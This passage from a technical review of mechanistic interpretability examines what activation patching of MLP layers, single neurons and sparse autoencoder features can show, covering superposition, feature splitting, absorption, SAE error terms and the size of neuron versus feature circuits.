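These results all come from GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the restoration experiment on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 known facts per model and adding noise to the subject. In most of the GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had the largest effects at the last subject token. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

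They then ran a version of the freezing experiment. For each model they selected the attention and MLP layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated, froze them at their corrupted values, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
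| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The two experiments give conflicting results about attention in the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues think that freezing understates attention's role because information can bypass a frozen attention layer. As a third test, they set the attention or MLP outputs to zero across five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention in Qwen greatly reduced this count, and they conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs in these models.

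That conclusion seems too strong. Freezing the MLPs also removes over 80% of the effect in Qwen, and replacing activations with zeros is unnatural. Early attention may instead assemble a subject's name from its tokens, with the MLPs then retrieving facts about it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) proposed something similar for GPT-J, where early attention also had a strong restoration effect but freezing attention barely changed the results. The split between model families isn't clean either. In the zeroing test, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention, and the 7B DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

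The depth of the peak also varies. *The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (2026) reports peaks at layer 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and layer 7 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, though for layers in general rather than MLPs specifically. The peak layer in GPT-2 XL is therefore a poor guide to the peak in other models. The largest model in either study has 14 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the pattern holds in today's frontier models.

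### What a layer's effect can support

A large effect from patching one MLP layer is evidence that task-relevant information passes through that layer's output, for the prompt pair and type of replacement tested. Patching a window of layers together gives evidence only about those layers as a group. A small effect is weaker evidence that a layer is uninvolved, because its effects may cancel out or other components may carry the same information.

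Patching a whole MLP layer doesn't identify the computation it performs. Nanda gives an example from IOI, patching the residual stream between prompts that differ in which name is repeated. The relevant information is at the repeated name until about layer 7 or 8, then moves to the end of the prompt. The model might detect the repetition before moving the result to the end, or it might move the name and detect the repetition there. Both would produce the same patching results. Wang and colleagues needed other experiments, including inspecting attention patterns, to work out the circuit. Similarly, an MLP that retrieves a city could have the same patch effect as one that only re-encodes a city retrieved earlier.

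A layer's effect also doesn't show how many neurons contribute to it. Patching a whole layer changes its output m by the sum of all the δ_i w_i, and later layers receive only that sum. If one neuron produces the entire change in one model, and 3,000 neurons each produce a small part of the same change in another, the two patch effects are equal as long as the later layers are identical.

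## Why does patching single neurons often show small, scattered effects?

When patching a whole MLP layer has a large effect, patching its neurons one at a time often shows that no single neuron accounts for much of it. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each piece of information over many neurons and uses each neuron for many pieces of information. Several other explanations also predict small, scattered effects.

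### More features than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture, and assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because an active feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere less often, and a nonlinearity can filter out small errors.

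In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

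Those two dimensions had no nonlinearity of their own, so they weren't strictly neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a nonlinearity to the compressed layer, the features lined up with neurons or small groups of neurons. With ten features and five neurons, common features got a neuron each. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, the network represented each one by a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. At frequencies between these two cases, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

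Another network learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, so a layer can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how much of this applies to real networks.

### The effect on a patch

Suppose a feature is spread evenly over k neurons, and the corrupted prompt removes it. If removing the feature changes the score by c, and the score responds linearly, patching any one of the k neurons changes the score by c/k. A cut-off on effect size excludes all k neurons if it is higher than |c|/k. With c = −2 and k = 100, each neuron has an effect of −0.02, so a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude all 100, although the layer's effect is 40 times the size of the cut-off.

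Later layers may not respond linearly, because not responding to weak signals helps filter out interference. If they don't respond to the first half of the signal, removing one of the feature's k neurons changes the score by 2c/k, where c is the feature's whole effect. That is still small for 100 neurons, but with only two, patching either one removes the whole effect. So superposition produces small effects only when the feature is spread over many neurons.

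Patching one neuron also disturbs the other features that use it. Suppose a second feature uses the same 100 neurons, with positive weights on the first 50 and equally large negative weights on the rest. Suppose also that switching it on raises the score by 4. Although the two prompts don't differ in this feature, lowering the activation of one of the first 50 neurons affects later layers as if the second feature were slightly weaker, and lowering one of the other 50 affects them as if it were slightly stronger.

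| Change in the score | Each of neurons 1–50 | Each of neurons 51–100 | All 100 patched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the task feature | −0.02 | −0.02 | −2 |
| Through the second feature | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Measured patch effect | −0.06 | +0.02 | −2 |

Patching all 100 neurons leaves the second feature unchanged because the disturbances cancel, but each single-neuron patch does disturb it. All 100 neurons contribute equally to the task feature, yet the cut-off of 0.05 now selects only the first 50. Their effects sum to −3, which is larger in magnitude than the layer's effect, and the other 50 neurons appear to work against the task. In a real layer, each neuron may contribute to many other features, so the disturbances would look more like noise. They also wouldn't cancel exactly, since the directions are only nearly perpendicular.

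### Greater-than, from layers to neurons

The greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small should favour end years after the start year, shows what happens when researchers follow one behaviour from layers down to neurons. Hanna and colleagues began by patching only each component's direct contribution to the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from 0) had the largest effects, along with one attention head in layer 9. They then compared the direct contributions of these MLPs with the contributions that pass through later MLPs:

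| MLP | Drop in performance when the direct contribution is patched | Drop when the contribution through later MLPs is patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly. The four MLPs and the attention heads that supply the start year kept 89.5% of the model's score when the researchers gave the rest of the model the corrupted prompt. When they corrupted this circuit and left the rest intact, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong endings than on right ones.

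MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which may reflect how long wars and similar events usually last. MLP 8 has no such pattern and mostly provides input to the other three.

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct contribution of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons. Most could be patched with almost no effect, and even the most important neurons did only part of the task. The fourth most important, for example, favours late years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year falls in about the last decade of the century, when few endings are correct. Summing the contributions of the top ten neurons gave a rough version of greater-than. Summing the top 100 or 200 (3% or 7% of the layer) gave a consistent step just after the start year. Hanna and colleagues judged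 this from heatmaps rather than from the task score, so it's hard to say how much of the layer's 56% the top ten account for.

Patching the top ten neurons together had a direct effect on the logits equal to the sum of their separate direct effects. We'd expect this, since a direct contribution passes only through the final normalisation before it reaches the logits. It is weak evidence that the neurons' total effects would add up, because those also pass through MLP 11 and the last attention layer.

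No neuron could do this task alone, and the task would require many neurons even without superposition, when each neuron serves only this task. A neuron's direct contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of logit changes, one for each possible ending. Changing the start year can change the multiplier but not the shape of the list, and the task needs a list that steps up at a different place for each start year. The dataset has 97 start years, from 02 to 98, and their step-shaped lists are linearly independent, so producing all of them exactly would take at least 97 neurons. GPT-2's actual outputs are smoother than these steps, so fewer neurons might approximate them well.

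### Neurons that respond to French and to "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that represent particular features in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to tell whether the feature is present.

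This was the case for features of the whole context, such as whether the text is in French or in a particular programming language. Gurnee and colleagues tested such neurons by setting one to zero throughout the text. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing the French neuron raised the average prediction loss on French text by 8% and had almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

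The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Larger models may spread the computation over more neurons, or they may have other ways to detect French text. Two models aren't enough to tell which. Either way, the neuron in the largest model has a small effect even though it seems to respond to just one feature, so a small patch effect is not evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

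The compound "social security" means something different from its two words separately, so a model benefits from detecting the pair. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 such compounds and found many early-layer neurons that detected a compound almost perfectly in the test data. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three such neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

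Superposition predicts this pattern, and compound words suit it well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of these features are never active at the same position. However, the evidence comes from activations rather than patches. It shows that the sum of the three neurons' activations carries the information, but not that later layers use that sum, or how much each neuron affects the output.

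### Arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched neurons in Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They took the replacement values from a randomly chosen arithmetic prompt with a different answer. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, a few neurons in each middle and late MLP had much larger average effects than the rest.

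In one study, researchers kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of the last 16 layers and replaced the other neurons' activations in those layers with their means. The model still answered well. The kept neurons were only about 1.5% of each layer, but they added up to 3,200 for each of the four arithmetic operations, which is more than an entire MLP layer of GPT-2 small. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits can be sparse on other tasks too.

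Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is highly active on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts that fit the rule.

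To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by 29% on average for prompts that fit the rule, more than for other prompts. They think the drop was only partial because some neurons don't respond to some prompts that fit their rule, and each prompt fits several rules. Next, for each prompt, they zeroed neurons that follow the rules relevant to it. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons that follow other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

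Which neurons seem important depends heavily on whether we measure effects on one prompt or average them over many. If answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, a neuron that affects only answers between 150 and 180 would matter on about 3% of prompts. If patching it changed the score by 0.5 on those prompts and by nothing on the rest, its average effect would be about 0.015.

### Factual recall

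*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to explain a distributed computation neuron by neuron, and it failed. It studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes. The researchers expected superposition because the model has many facts to store, and because a name at a given position refers to only one athlete, so facts about different athletes don't interfere.

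The researchers narrowed the lookup of an athlete's sport down to five early MLP layers, 2 to 6, which combine the tokens of a name into a representation of the person. Extracted from the model and run separately, these layers could still identify the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. A simple linear projection of their output gives the sport. But the researchers couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one of the five layers, and they say they fell short of their main goal. Their best guess is that the layers work like a large lookup table, with no meaningful intermediate steps. They recommend studying the output of these layers and treating the lookup as a black box.

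Small, scattered effects are consistent with superposition but don't establish it. They could come from one feature spread across many neurons or from several separate mechanisms. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several independent mechanisms contribute to factual recall, and that their contributions add up on the correct answer. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and built MLPs that store chosen facts instead of reverse-engineering trained ones.

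### How to tell the explanations apart

Small average effects have at least four possible explanations. One feature may be spread over many neurons, as in superposition. Several neurons may each be sufficient on their own, so removing any one changes little. Different neurons may matter on different prompts, so averaging makes them all look unimportant. Or each answer may depend on many small rules. In all four cases, self-repair by later layers can shrink the effects further.

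The explanations make different predictions about other experiments:

| Explanation | Single-neuron effects on one prompt | Group patch compared with the sum of single effects | Patching one fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature spread over many neurons | All small, from the same neurons on every prompt | About equal | Reproduces most of the layer's effect |
| Redundancy | All small | Larger | Reproduces most of the layer's effect |
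| Averaging over varied prompts | A few large, from different neurons on different prompts | About equal | Reproduces little on any one prompt |
| Many small rules | Many small or moderate, from an overlapping set on each prompt | About equal | Reproduces only part |

These are idealised cases, in which the score is close to linear apart from the redundancy. A real behaviour can combine several of them.

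The easiest check is to look at effects on individual prompts before averaging them. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, only one of which was active for any given athlete. A probe for whether a name belongs to an athlete may therefore need several neurons, which could be mistaken for superposition. If a prompt set covered five sports equally, each neuron's average effect would be only a fifth of its effect on athletes in its sport. Checking which neurons are active together won't settle every case, though. A model could represent a living female footballer with three neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays football". All three would be active together, but each would have its own meaning. A researcher could identify them with prompt pairs that change only one of the three properties.

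Another test is to rank the neurons by their single effects and patch the top 1, 10, 100 and so on together. The ranking and the test should use different prompts, because picking the largest of thousands of noisy estimates exaggerates them. Random groups of the same size provide a baseline. If the group's effect grows in line with the sum of the single effects, redundancy is unlikely to be the main explanation. In the example with two features, patching the top 50 neurons together changes the score by −3, while patching all 100 changes it by −2. An overshoot like this suggests that single-neuron patches disturb other features, although neurons that actually work against the task would also produce it.

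Ranking works badly for redundant neurons, since their single effects are all close to zero. Denoising is better at finding these, since restoring any one of them brings back the behaviour, whereas restoring one of 100 neurons that share a feature brings back only about a hundredth of it. Denoising doesn't separate superposition from many small rules, and for that it helps to patch a direction. If d is a vector of length 1 in the space of neurons, and a and a′ are the layer's activations on the two prompts, the patch is

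a_new = a + (d·a′ − d·a) d

This changes the activations only along d. In the example with two features, the task feature's direction has a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 neurons. Patching along that direction changes each neuron slightly and changes the score by the full −2.

The direction has to come from prompts other than the pair being patched, for instance as the difference between the average activations with and without the feature. For any single pair, patching along the direction from a to a′ reproduces the whole-layer patch exactly, whatever the layer computes. So a direction is only informative if it works unchanged across many new pairs.

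On the greater-than task, we should expect no single direction to be enough, because the layer has to produce differently shaped outputs for different start years. In a related experiment, Hanna and colleagues took the attention heads that supply the start year and removed from their output all the information about it that a linear classifier could extract. The score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the model could mostly do without that information. A researcher who finds a direction that predicts a feature therefore still has to patch it to find out whether the model uses it.

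Even if one direction passes all these tests, the model may not be using superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a layer could spread its features over many neurons without having more features than neurons, simply by using directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Superposition is a claim about all the features in a layer together, so patching on one task can't prove it. Patching the same neurons on unrelated text would at least show whether they have other functions, as many neurons would need to in a layer with more features than neurons.

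## What changes when the unit is a sparse autoencoder feature?

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provide thousands of candidate directions for patching without requiring labelled prompts. They also tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6, using "neuron" in the paper's broad sense. However, the effect of patching a feature depends on the SAE as well as the model.

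### Patching one feature

Let y be the activation to be decomposed, such as an MLP layer's output at one token position. A typical SAE first computes the feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc (y − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The SAE then rewrites y as

y = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_K d_K + b_dec + ε

Each d_j is a fixed direction of length 1, and b_dec is a constant vector. The error term ε is what the rest of the sum does not reproduce, so the equation holds exactly. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the sum of the f_j, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer SAEs instead keep only the k largest f_j. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on the six MLP layers of Pythia-70M, the average number of active features ranged from 5 to 160 across layers, and the reconstructions explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

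To patch feature j:

1. Run the model on the second prompt, encode its activation y′ and save f_j′.
2. Run the model on the first prompt as far as y, and compute its features and ε.
3. Replace f_j with f_j′, keep the other features and ε as they are, and add everything up again.
4. Let the rest of the model recompute, and measure the change in the score.

Patching feature j changes the activation from y to y + (f_j′ − f_j) d_j. This has the same form as a neuron patch, which changes the layer's output by (a_i′ − a_i) w_i. But the model computes a_i itself, while f_j is the SAE's estimate of how strongly feature j is present.

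The error term has to stay fixed when a researcher changes a feature. Recomputing it as the original y minus the new reconstruction would cancel the change exactly, and every feature would have an effect of zero. Marks and colleagues had to block the same cancellation when they computed gradients.

Leaving ε out is also a mistake. Suppose that replacing y with its reconstruction lowers the logit difference by 0.40, and that two features have true effects of −0.05 and 0. Without the error term, their measured effects would be about −0.45 and −0.40, so both would look important. Comparing against a run that also omits ε removes this offset, but then you measure the features' effects in a damaged model.

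In Pythia-70M, replacing one MLP output with its SAE reconstruction raised the average prediction loss by 0.06 to 0.15, and replacing the residual stream at one layer raised it by 0.24 to 0.58. Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered relative to zeroing the activation, which makes the damage look smaller. The SAE that raised the loss by 0.58 recovered 95% by this measure, but only because zeroing the residual stream there raises the loss by more than 10.

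Even patching every feature at once doesn't reproduce a patch of the whole activation, because

y′ − y = Σ (f_j′ − f_j) d_j + (ε′ − ε)

A researcher can therefore patch the error term as a unit too, by replacing ε with ε′. Unlike a feature, the error term has no fixed direction, and its effect can be small because the effects of several missing features cancel out.

### Output features and hidden-vector features

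For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained their MLP SAEs on the output m. For Gemma 2 2B they used published SAEs, trained on the MLP's output after a further normalisation step. A researcher could also train an SAE on the hidden vector a. Each direction d_j then has one entry per neuron, and changing f_j by δ changes the layer's output by

δ (d_j1 w_1 + d_j2 w_2 + … + d_jn w_n)

where d_ji is the entry for neuron i. A hidden-vector feature is thus a fixed, weighted group of neurons, and the weights show which neurons it involves. An output feature doesn't come with such a list. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons produce an output with 768 coordinates, so infinitely many changes to the neurons would produce the same change in the output.

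The two kinds of SAE also differ in how their errors affect the model. Part of the error in reconstructing the hidden vector may have no effect on the layer's output, because the neuron changes cancel when projected to the output, whereas any error in reconstructing the output reaches the residual stream. Neither kind of SAE shows how the layer computes a feature from its input, which is what transcoders are designed to do.

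### Error terms in a circuit

Marks and colleagues build circuits from both features and error terms. For each SAE and each token position, every feature is one node and the whole error vector is another. They estimate each node's effect with gradients, average over prompts and keep the nodes whose effects exceed a cut-off. An error node with a large effect therefore enters the circuit even though nobody can say what it represents. In their diagrams, they could label error nodes only by their position or by the features around them.

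They tested the faithfulness of these circuits on subject-verb agreement. The test covered only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the held-out prompts used different ones. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did some damage. Removing the residual stream's error nodes as well severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful the circuit could become.

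One likely reason is that leaving out an MLP's error changes only one of the many vectors that make up the residual stream, while leaving out the stream's own error changes everything that later layers receive. The result is fairly encouraging for MLP features, at least on a simple grammatical task. It might not hold for factual recall, where an SAE would need features for many rarely mentioned people and places.

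The reverse test removed a few of the circuit's features from the full model but kept every error term. Performance on the task collapsed. The features also did badly without the residual stream's error terms. Because the behaviour depends on both, we can't divide it into percentages due to features and to errors.

### Would a larger dictionary remove the error?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error terms of residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the best linear map from the activation y to its error ε. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, whereas it would explain almost none if the errors were unstructured noise. Engels et al. call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

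Linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as we'd expect if it contains features that smaller SAEs haven't learned. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed about the same size across SAEs with similar numbers of active features. If this trend continues, widening an SAE will not remove its error term. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error. The difference is modest but fits their view that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

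Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction plus one part of the error. Adding either part reduced the increase in prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. This result is an average over ordinary text and comes from SAEs on the residual stream, so it doesn't show how much a particular task depends on an MLP's error term. Measuring that would require patching the error term on the task itself.

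A small SAE and a larger one tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. Repeating an experiment with a larger dictionary is therefore a weak check, since both dictionaries may have large errors on the same prompts.

Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that these errors raised the loss more than random vectors of the same length did. Other researchers later found that the difference disappeared when the comparison vector pointed from one real activation towards another.

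### Feature splitting

Dictionary width affects how large each feature's effect looks. Bart Bussmann and others, cited by Engels and colleagues, found two kinds of new feature in larger SAEs. Some represent things that a smaller SAE missed, and others are finer versions of features it already had (feature splitting).

Suppose a narrow SAE has one feature for plural nouns, and patching it lowers the agreement score by 1.2 on every prompt. A wider SAE might instead have four features, for plural people, animals, vehicles and other objects. The prompt set contains equal numbers of each, and a feature enters the circuit if its average effect is at least 0.5 in either direction.

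| Dictionary | Effects on one prompt | Average effect of each feature | Features in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plural feature | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1 |
| Four features, one active per prompt | −1.2 for the active feature, 0 for the others | −0.3 | 0 |
| Four similar features, all active together | −0.3 each | −0.3 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, and only the dictionary differs. The cut-off keeps the plural feature in the first row but nothing in the other two. Lowering it to 0.2 would give circuits of one feature and four features for the same behaviour. A claim such as "this behaviour uses 50 features" therefore depends partly on the SAE. Neuron counts don't have this problem, because the model's architecture fixes the number of neurons.

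The second and third rows differ in their effects on individual prompts. Patching all four features together gives −1.2 in both cases, if the score is roughly linear. Comparing dictionaries by the joint effects of groups of related features is therefore safer than comparing them by the effects of single features. Choosing the groups takes some judgement, since features with similar labels don't necessarily have the same function.

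### Absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. In absorption, the general feature remains, but a more specific feature activates in its place on some inputs. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption.

Suppose the activation at "cats" is p + c, where p represents "plural", c represents "cat", and the two directions are perpendicular with length 1. If each direction has its own feature, both features have an activation of 1, and the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "cats" feature pointing along (p + c)/√2 reconstructs the vector equally well with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, so its penalty is lower. If "cats" is common enough to justify its own feature, training can favour this solution, with the plural feature inactive on "cats" but active on other plural nouns.

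Now suppose that we patch from "The cats" to "The cat", where the activation is c, and that the SAE represents "cat" with a feature along c.

| What the patch replaces | Resulting activation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The plural feature | p + c | Nothing, because the feature is zero on both prompts |
| The "cats" feature | 0 | Both the plural and the word's identity disappear |
| The "cats" and "cat" features together | c | Only the plural disappears |
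| The component along p | c | Only the plural disappears |

The first patch suggests that the model doesn't use a plural representation here, although p is present in the activation and may well determine the verb. The second patch removes too much, because it takes c out of the activation even though both prompts are about cats. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of grammatical number with the effect of losing the word itself.

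Averaging over nouns can hide one that the feature doesn't affect. If patching the plural feature changes the score by −1.2 on nine nouns and by 0 on "cats", the average is −1.08, which could pass for a consistent effect. A researcher who deletes the feature to remove the behaviour would find that the behaviour remains for "cats".

The last row of the table suggests a check using the direction patch from the previous section, which measures how far y extends along p instead of relying on the SAE's encoder. If patching along a feature's direction has a clear effect on prompts where the feature is inactive, absorption could explain it, but so could an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with p.

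### Do feature patches act selectively?

Despite these problems, patching features can be more selective than patching neurons. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender and profession coincided perfectly. They inspected the 67 features in the classifier's Pythia-70M circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its predictions' agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Zeroing random features had almost no effect.

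For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender signal, then removed them. Profession accuracy rose only to 75.5%, and the match with gender was still 73.2%, because many of these neurons also helped to identify the profession. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers set the features to zero but the neurons to their mean values. Removing neurons worked less well than removing features, even though choosing the neurons with the balanced data gave that method an advantage.

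An example from biology shows a larger contrast, but the evidence is weaker. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in tens of millions of cells, with genes in place of words. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on both models' residual streams and labelled features by matching their most strongly activating genes to databases of biological functions. He then set 50 labelled Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, and divided the average logit change at genes matching the label by the average change at other genes. This ratio had a median of 2.36, was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features, and was 114.5 for one.

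Whole components had seemed not to matter in a companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026). It tested how well attention scores from Geneformer predict which genes respond when an experiment suppresses another gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the 50 attention heads that best matched known gene regulation had no significant effect, and zeroing the MLP in layer 15, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697.

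Kendiukhov concludes that the model's biological computations are in features, not in individual heads or MLP layers, but the two experiments measured different things. The feature experiment compared logit changes between two groups of genes, while the component experiment tested the prediction of laboratory results. Removing a component can change the logits a lot without affecting that prediction. Kendiukhov found that removing the heads linked to gene regulation changed the logits 23 times as much as removing an equal number of random heads.

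The MLP result may also reflect where the ablation test measured attention. The baseline of 0.704 is the same as the reported score for attention in layer 13. If the test took its attention scores from that layer, zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 couldn't have changed them, because those MLPs all come after layer 13's attention.

The feature ratios also have weaknesses. An SAE feature is inactive at most positions, and zeroing it directly changes the activation only where it was active. The labels came from the genes that activate the feature most, so some concentration of the effect on those genes is expected by construction. The ratio also uses averages of signed changes, so increases and decreases at other genes can cancel and make it very large. For the feature with a ratio of 114.5, the average change at other genes was only 0.002. The procedure also replaced the activation with the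 SAE's output, which dropped the error term that accounted for about 18% of the variance at that layer.

In scGPT, none of the 50 tested features had a ratio above 2, and the median was 0.98. Kendiukhov suspects this is because the experiment gave every gene the same placeholder activity level instead of its real one. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) later found that zeroing scGPT's features did change features in later layers, even though the first experiment had found no selective effect on the logits. The changes that passed the later study's cut-off had an average standardised size of 1.40, compared with 1.05 in Geneformer. A fairer test of the contrast between features and components would be to zero whole MLP layers in both models and compute the same logit ratio for the same groups of genes.

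## Do circuits of sparse features need fewer units than circuits of neurons?

Two studies of subject-verb agreement disagree about whether feature circuits need fewer units than neuron circuits. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes (SAE features and error terms) account for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, whereas about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding counts were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits can be just as small as feature circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, they reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons.

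Much of the disagreement comes from which numbers in the model count as neurons and how researchers rank them.

### Hidden neurons and output coordinates

Marks and colleagues used "neurons" broadly, for coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons a_i instead. They ranked these and MLP output coordinates by integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient over several steps between a unit's values on the two prompts. The circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those of MLP output coordinates.

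The likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, so mixing those coordinates before the nonlinearity would change what the layer computes. This makes the hidden neurons a privileged basis, which is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. The coordinates of the output m aren't privileged, because the layer adds m to the residual stream, and later layers read the stream through matrices that combine all its coordinates. We could rotate Llama's residual stream, adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, and get a model with identical outputs. Each coordinate of m, and any circuit built from those coordinates, would then mean something different.

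Suppose one hidden neuron produces a behaviour by moving the output along w_i, and the score rises in proportion to this movement. In Llama 3.1 8B, w_i has 4,096 entries. If they are normally distributed, reproducing half of this one neuron's effect takes about the 500 largest output coordinates. Real output directions may be more uneven, which would lower the number.

The attribution scores fit this explanation. Hidden neurons had a wider spread of scores and more outliers than output coordinates, so the scores of the top few neurons added up to a larger total. The top output coordinates also clustered in the last two layers, while the top hidden neurons came from a wider range of depths.

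### Ranking the neurons with RelP

Arora and colleagues reused the four sentence types and much of the code from the earlier study. For each type, they scored every unit on the training pairs, kept the top k, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs. For comparison, they took SAE features from Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs with eight features per coordinate.

Under IG, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass and treats some nonlinear factors as constants during it, closed the gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of MLP features, but it helped the neurons more. The paper shows this with curves of faithfulness and completeness against circuit size, but it doesn't give a comparable count for features. RelP was used only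 to choose the units. The resulting circuits were tested on the original model, so RelP's simplifications couldn't directly inflate the scores.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), a shared set of tests for circuit-finding methods, RelP also matched or beat the alternatives on average. The circuits in that test consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the result supports RelP but does not compare neurons with features.

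In a further experiment, the researchers ranked units without corrupted prompts, using zero as the comparison value. Hidden neurons then gave the smallest circuits of all the representations tested, even under IG. This matters because many behaviours have no obvious corrupted prompt.

The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, circuits of hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and performed close to SAE features. Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 neurons to explain half of the behaviour in this same model. A hundredth of that is 500, which equals their feature count, but the match is only suggestive because their neurons also included coordinates of attention outputs and the residual stream.

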